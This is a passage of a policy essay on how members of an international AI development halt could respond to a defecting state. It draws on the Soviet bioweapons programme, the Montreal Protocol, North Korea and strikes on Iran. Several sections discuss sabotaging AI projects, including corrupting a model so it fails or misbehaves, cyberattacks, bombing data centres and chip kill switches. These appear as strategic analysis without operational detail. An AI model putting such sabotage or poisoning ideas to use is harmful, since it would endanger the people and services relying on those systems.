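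It took 15 years to settle the cause of a disaster that had killed dozens of people in a large city. The amount released is still in dispute. Meselson estimated a gram at most, which could have come from the defensive research that the convention allows, while American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. An accident during a halt in AI development could lead to a similar dispute. Other governments might learn that a powerful system had caused harm but be unable to tell whether its owner had trained it before or during the halt.

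The accusations did not stop the programme. The Soviet Union moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days.

### Pasechnik, Alibek and the inspections

The first senior insider to defect was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes and fled to Britain in October 1989, according to the University of Maryland (2013). By then the convention had been in force for more than 14 years. Even if the programme had only 25,000 staff throughout, they had done about 360,000 person-years of work before he defected. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would be expected to run for more than three centuries before a senior insider defected. The comparison is very rough, since Soviet citizens could seldom travel and most of the staff knew only their own part of the work. But it is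 a reason to be cautious about relying on whistleblowers in a closed country.

Britain and the United States asked Moscow in March 1990 to end the programme. Over the next year and a half, their leaders and diplomats raised the subject as many as 15 times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. The two governments kept most of this pressure private, perhaps because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while negotiating with him over Germany and nuclear arms.

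Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, was more open. In February 1992, as Russia's president, he told President George Bush that the American accusations were true. In April he decreed that Russia would respect the convention, and in May he repeated the admission in a newspaper interview. That autumn a second senior defector, Ken Alibek, arrived in the United States. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and had developed an especially lethal strain of anthrax.

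The generals who had run the programme kept their jobs, and in September 1992 Britain and the United States said the programme was still going on. Russia then signed a joint statement promising access to its biological sites. Under the terms reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, visitors to military sites would have "unrestricted access" and could take samples, interview staff, and make audio and video recordings. Russia could make similar visits in return.

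Russia never carried out the part about military sites. In 1994 a British minister told Parliament that experts had visited five non-military sites since November 1992 (Hansard, 1994). A later answer listed four, all visited in October 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1999). Talks on the military laboratories ended in 1996 without result. Western aid for converting the civilian institutes did more to open them up, because foreign partners could see what went on there. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016, and Russia had returned to denying that an offensive programme ever existed. Nobody outside Russia can say for certain whether or when the whole programme ended.

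### Talks on verification

In 1994 the parties to the convention set up a group to draft measures for strengthening it. After seven years the group had a text that provided for declarations of relevant sites, visits to them and investigations of suspected violations, according to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. The chairman had already weakened the text to meet American objections. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that the United States still rejected it in 2001 and, to the surprise of most other governments, rejected the whole negotiation too. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose companies' secrets and American defensive research.

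Daley sees the same problem with inspecting data centres, but it is worse in biology, where there is no equivalent of counting chips.

The parties did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they created a working group. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the group had provisionally agreed 93.5% of its text and had five working days left, all in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The text would set up bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, but its part on verification mostly lists what further talks might cover, so even an agreement would not lead to inspections soon. When the last session opened on 7 December, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres,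 told delegates that the convention still had no means of verifying compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Why the United States did not rearm

The convention is still in force, with nearly 190 parties, and the United States continued to comply when the Soviet Union did not. The convention therefore survived the violation in two of the three senses set out earlier. It did badly in the third, reducing the danger itself, because the threat of biological war grew for almost two decades under a treaty meant to remove it. Nobody used the Soviet weapons in a war, but the convention had little to do with that.

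A common explanation for American restraint is that biological weapons had little military value. Soviet generals were divided on this, and Alibek argues from experience in *Biohazard* that the sceptics are wrong. But American policy depended on what Americans believed, and in any case a stock of anthrax does not protect a country from an attack with plague. Vaccines and masks might, and because the convention allows research on both, the United States could strengthen its defences without breaking the treaty.

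An AI defector would be different, because a more capable model is useful to its owner as soon as it is finished, and the other parties might need one about as good to defend their computer networks against it. The explanation applies to AI only where loss of control is the main danger, because a second uncontrollable system would not protect against the first.

Nuclear deterrence also made restraint easier. The Soviet scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed were too junior to know the war plans, but most of the uses they described were in wars that had already become nuclear. Whatever prevented a nuclear war would have prevented those uses too. Nuclear weapons might similarly deter a state from using advanced AI in an open attack. They would be much less useful against a rival quietly gaining an economic or military lead, since no single step would justify a nuclear threat. They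 cannot deter accidents, and the only people the Soviet programme is known to have killed in large numbers were Soviet citizens.

The United States stayed in the convention even after it concluded that the Soviet Union was violating it, so uncertainty does not explain why it stayed. The State Department and the intelligence agencies disagreed in 1980, but from 1984 the American government told Congress every year that the Soviet Union was in violation, according to *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992). After Pasechnik defected, the government also had a witness, and it still did not rearm. Doubt may have made it harder to unite other countries against Moscow.

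The United States could also wait for better evidence, because Soviet biological weapons would matter only in a major war. The detection lag was about 175 months, counted from the convention's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection. In Gan's model of an AI halt, the lag can be at most 31 months.

Nixon's reasons for stopping are probably a better explanation than any of these. He gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty or a Soviet promise, because he thought the country was better off without them. His decision didn't depend on Soviet restraint, so Soviet cheating didn't remove the reason for it. Most AI companies, by contrast, say they would stop for long only if their rivals did. A halt would be much more likely to survive a defection if its members had concluded that a more capable model would be bad for them whether or not anyone else built one.

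### Resilience or failure

CBW Events (2026) describes an underlying success in the convention's record, because biological weapons never became as widespread as many people had feared. This is a fair point, since most countries that could have built such weapons apparently did not, although Iraq and South Africa also had secret programmes. Leitenberg finds that almost nothing spread from the Soviet programme, even when the state collapsed and its scientists went unpaid. The convention also gave Britain and the United States legal grounds to demand an end to the Soviet programme, which Gorbachev denied and Yeltsin later admitted.

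The evidence of failure is at least as strong. The treaty helped the violator by making others less careful. In Britain, it encouraged a feeling that the country could cut spending on biological defence, while the Soviet Union was working on germs that existing vaccines and antibiotics would not stop. The Soviet Union faced almost no penalty for violating the treaty. The collapse of the Soviet state ended most of the programme, but even then the military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

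Both views can be right, because the convention did fairly well at keeping most countries from acquiring biological weapons but very badly at restraining the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme. Such a ban is worth having if each extra arsenal adds to the danger. It is worth much less if a single violator is enough to defeat its purpose, as critics of an AI halt believe.

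## What the others can do about a known defector

After Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, Britain and the United States spent years asking Moscow to end it. The members of an AI halt might not have that long. They could tolerate a defector, offer it something in return for stopping, cut off its trade and chips, resume development themselves, sabotage its project, or attack it. All of these could work against a country with a few thousand imported chips, but very few would work against China or the United States.

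### Tolerating the defector

Tolerating a defector makes sense when it cannot reach the dangerous level before the halt ends. The members can watch it and decide in advance what would make them act, such as a large purchase of chips. This takes no time and provokes nobody, but it may encourage others to stay out, and MIRI warns that reluctance to join could spread. Watching outsiders also costs money, which is hardest on members with small economies.

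If the others tolerate a defector that is a major power, they accept that it will probably succeed. They might still choose this if their main fear is loss of control, since building a second uncontrollable system would only add to the danger. They could then share their safety research with the defector and hope it uses that research.

### Rewards for joining: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It could have failed in the way critics expect an AI halt to fail, with manufacturers moving to countries that still made CFCs.

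The Montreal Protocol took effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of world CFC consumption had ratified it, so no country had to make cuts alone. Members then stopped buying CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling to them. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to pay for a fund to cover the developing countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations now belongs.

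The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade measures much of the credit. Suppose complying costs a country 10, and losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost it 25. If members account for a share s of that trade, staying out costs 25s, while joining costs 10 plus 25(1 − s) because members give up trade with outsiders. Joining is cheaper once s exceeds 0.7. Each new member raises s for the countries still outside, so membership can tip from partial to universal, and members rarely have to carry out the threat to cut off trade.

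An AI coalition could copy much of this. MIRI proposes technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members, and a ban on importing AI services from non-members. These terms would be a good deal for a country that mainly wants to use AI.

A country that hopes to win the race would give up far more than 10 by joining. If it valued its chance of winning at 40, it would stay out even if every other country joined, because all its trade is worth only 25. The Montreal Protocol also required a smaller sacrifice than a halt would. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and American officials had calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone.

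Inducements can work on a hostile government for a while. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors. The freeze held until 2002, when it collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. Rewarding a defector also gives other governments a reason to start a project and wait for an offer.

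### Sanctions and chips: North Korea

Cutting off chip supplies is a credible threat against a country that cannot make its own. It immediately stops the defector's stock from growing, but the chips already there keep running. If a fifth of the remaining chips fail or become useless each year, about half are left after three years. This decline is too slow to prevent a dangerous training run if the defector already has enough chips for one.

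Wider sanctions take even longer. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. When it left in January 2003, it argued that only that one day of notice remained. According to Finke, it blamed American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors.

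The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them several times. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017, and by 2025 outside experts thought it had around 50 warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Scher and colleagues, who want an AI treaty that includes sanctions, concede that sanctions were not enough in North Korea's case.

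North Korea is poor and isolated, but China, which accounts for nearly all its trade, protected it because it did not want the country to collapse. A small country that defected from an AI halt would have no such protector if the United States and China were both in the halt. If China itself defected, sanctions would hurt the countries that imposed them, most of which trade heavily with it. If the United States defected, Taiwan and the Netherlands could withhold chips and chipmaking machines, but they would be punishing the country they rely on for defence. Members might well disagree about who should bear the harm, and that dispute could end the halt.

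### Resuming development

A major power can respond to a defector by resuming development itself. This could take a month or two if its teams are ready, and much longer otherwise. Gan's model showed that the threat to resume is credible only if a race would not be so deadly that the major power would do better to wait.

Two arms treaties ended in roughly this way. Scher and colleagues write that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, although neither party had defected. Finke reports that President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". So a small outsider can cause a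 major power to leave an agreement, even when the other major power is complying.

Members of an AI halt could respond to a defector by resuming development only in part. Finke expects a halt based on a compute limit to end through gradual increases in that limit. Members could raise the limit in the same way, by just enough to stay ahead of the defector. This would be safer than an unrestricted race, but each increase would bring them closer to the systems they had agreed not to build.

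### Sabotage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will disable a rival's AI project if it threatens to make that rival dominant. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They reason that a rival's superintelligence would put everyone's survival at risk if the rival lost control of it, and would let the rival dominate everyone else if it kept control. Each state therefore has a reason to attack such a project before it is finished, and the threat of attack gives each state a reason not to start one.

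*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that, without a treaty, states may by default sabotage one another's AI projects. They could begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting a model so that it fails or misbehaves. In extreme cases they could destroy data centres or the factories that supply them with chips. A convincing enough threat of sabotage would deter these projects without any attack.

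Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, with weapons that are ready to launch. MAIM depends on prevention, so a state has to find the project, judge that it is dangerous and stop it in time.

It is hard to judge when to attack because AI improves gradually and no particular model is obviously the right target. A state might strike an ordinary commercial project or wait until it was too late. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. A halt would help because a training run above an agreed limit is a much clearer provocation than general progress in AI.

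Stopping a defector's project may be harder than finding it. The developer can spread its chips over many sites and keep copies of its model in several places, since a trillion weights at two bytes each fit on a two-terabyte drive. Sabotage might delay the project by only a few months, and the saboteurs would then have to break in again after the developer had improved its security. If the saboteurs had halted their own AI development, they might be using older models against a defector with better ones. Poisoning the model could also make a dangerous system less predictable.

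Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough. The alternative is to bomb data centres, but they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They add that either might still run that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

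A rough calculation shows why timing matters. Suppose a state counts a rival's dominance as a loss of 50 and a nuclear war as a loss of 100. It thinks an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. If q is the chance that the project would succeed without an attack, attacking prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 50q, or 25q, and adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 100, or 5. The attack is worthwhile only if q is above 20%. Against a small country whose retaliation would add an expected loss of just 1, the threshold is 4%.

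The threat to attack a major power is least believable early on, when there would still be time to try again if the attack failed. By the time it becomes believable, the defector's project may be nearly finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation.

### Force: the attacks on Iran

Iran's nuclear programme has faced both sabotage and military force. Around 2010 a cyberweapon called Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran later installed thousands more. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined the attack nine days later.

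The bombing quickly destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be working, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. But Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. As of November 2026, it had not told them what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at an undamaged power station.

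Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. Many governments condemned the American and Israeli strikes. By November the US Defense Department estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war.

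Iran may now leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Later that month, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported, the head of a parliamentary committee said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leaders.

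The attacks greatly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, and Iran is not known to have built a bomb. But inspectors now know much less about the programme than before. Members of an AI halt could face the same problem if they bombed a data centre and the defector had already moved its weights and some of its chips. Other governments may also have noticed that nobody has attacked North Korea in this way since it got the bomb, and a defector could conclude that it is safest to finish quickly.

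### Protective actions in the draft treaty

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a member suspected of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can call for an inspection within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

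Protective actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them against any country, inside or outside the treaty, if credible evidence shows that the country is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules. Except in an emergency, members must first try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publicly state its targets and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the target country's government. Members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews each action.

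The drafters argue that explicit terms make deterrence more effective and misuse less likely. Their terms reduce the uncertainty about red lines that weakens MAIM. The whole sequence could work against a small country, where the United States and China would be acting together.

The terms are much weaker against China and the United States themselves. The council decides on inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could still take protective action against the other without the council's approval, but it would then be relying on a nuclear-armed country to keep its promise not to retaliate while under attack.

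### Leaving the agreement

The draft treaty also tries to stop a member from leaving in order to race. Finke worries more about an outsider catching up with members that keep to the limits. Their terms differ accordingly:

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the agreement | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
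| Grounds | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Chips of a member that leaves | Removed or permanently disabled | No special rule |

Under the draft treaty, a country that leaves remains subject to protective actions if it works towards superintelligence. The council can also cap the production of AI chips so that no member stockpiles them for a sprint after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their withdrawal terms go beyond the precedents they could readily find. A government that has decided to race is unlikely to spend a year helping others disable its chips.

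They mention stronger options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the main data centres could be built in third countries. Such switches might stop even a major power without an attack, if it could not remove them first. They would also be dangerous, because a mistake or a hacker could shut down AI services that a whole country relied on. Finke assumes no such switches exist, in which case the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

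Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal is fairly short. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28% had a notice period of four months or less. Negotiators could make 12 months the default, which would leave time to deal with a departing member, and allow four if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was about to pass the limit.

Removing the right to withdraw would not completely prevent withdrawals either. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty in rare cases after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks this could apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

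### States too powerful to coerce

Critics of a halt doubt that any of this would restrain a large country. The Internet Governance Project, an American research group, argues that even if violations were easy to detect, nobody could enforce a pause on "recalcitrant governments of sufficient size and power". It does not expect rival governments to let each other inspect their most advanced hardware and software. It also says that the main problem is getting rivals to commit to an institution that might make them lose an advantage, and that better verification research will not solve this.

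The critics are largely right that a halt would be hard to enforce against China or the United States. Sanctions failed to disarm North Korea, whose economy is hundreds of times smaller than China's. An attack on either power could lead to nuclear war. A shutdown switch would work only if the country had agreed to install it and did not tamper with it.

A major power can have reasons other than coercion to comply with a halt. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the Partial Test Ban Treaty for decades although neither could force the other to, partly because each knew the other could resume the banned tests. A halt between the United States and China would depend on the same kind of reciprocity, and on both governments continuing to believe that a race was too dangerous. If one stopped believing this, the other could slow its AI development by withholding chips and expertise, but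 probably could not stop it.

Smaller countries are in a different position if the two powers agree, because they depend on the coalition for chips and could not easily find another protector. The exceptions are nuclear-armed countries with little AI industry of their own, such as Russia and Pakistan. The coalition could refuse to sell them chips, but it could not safely bomb the chips they already had.
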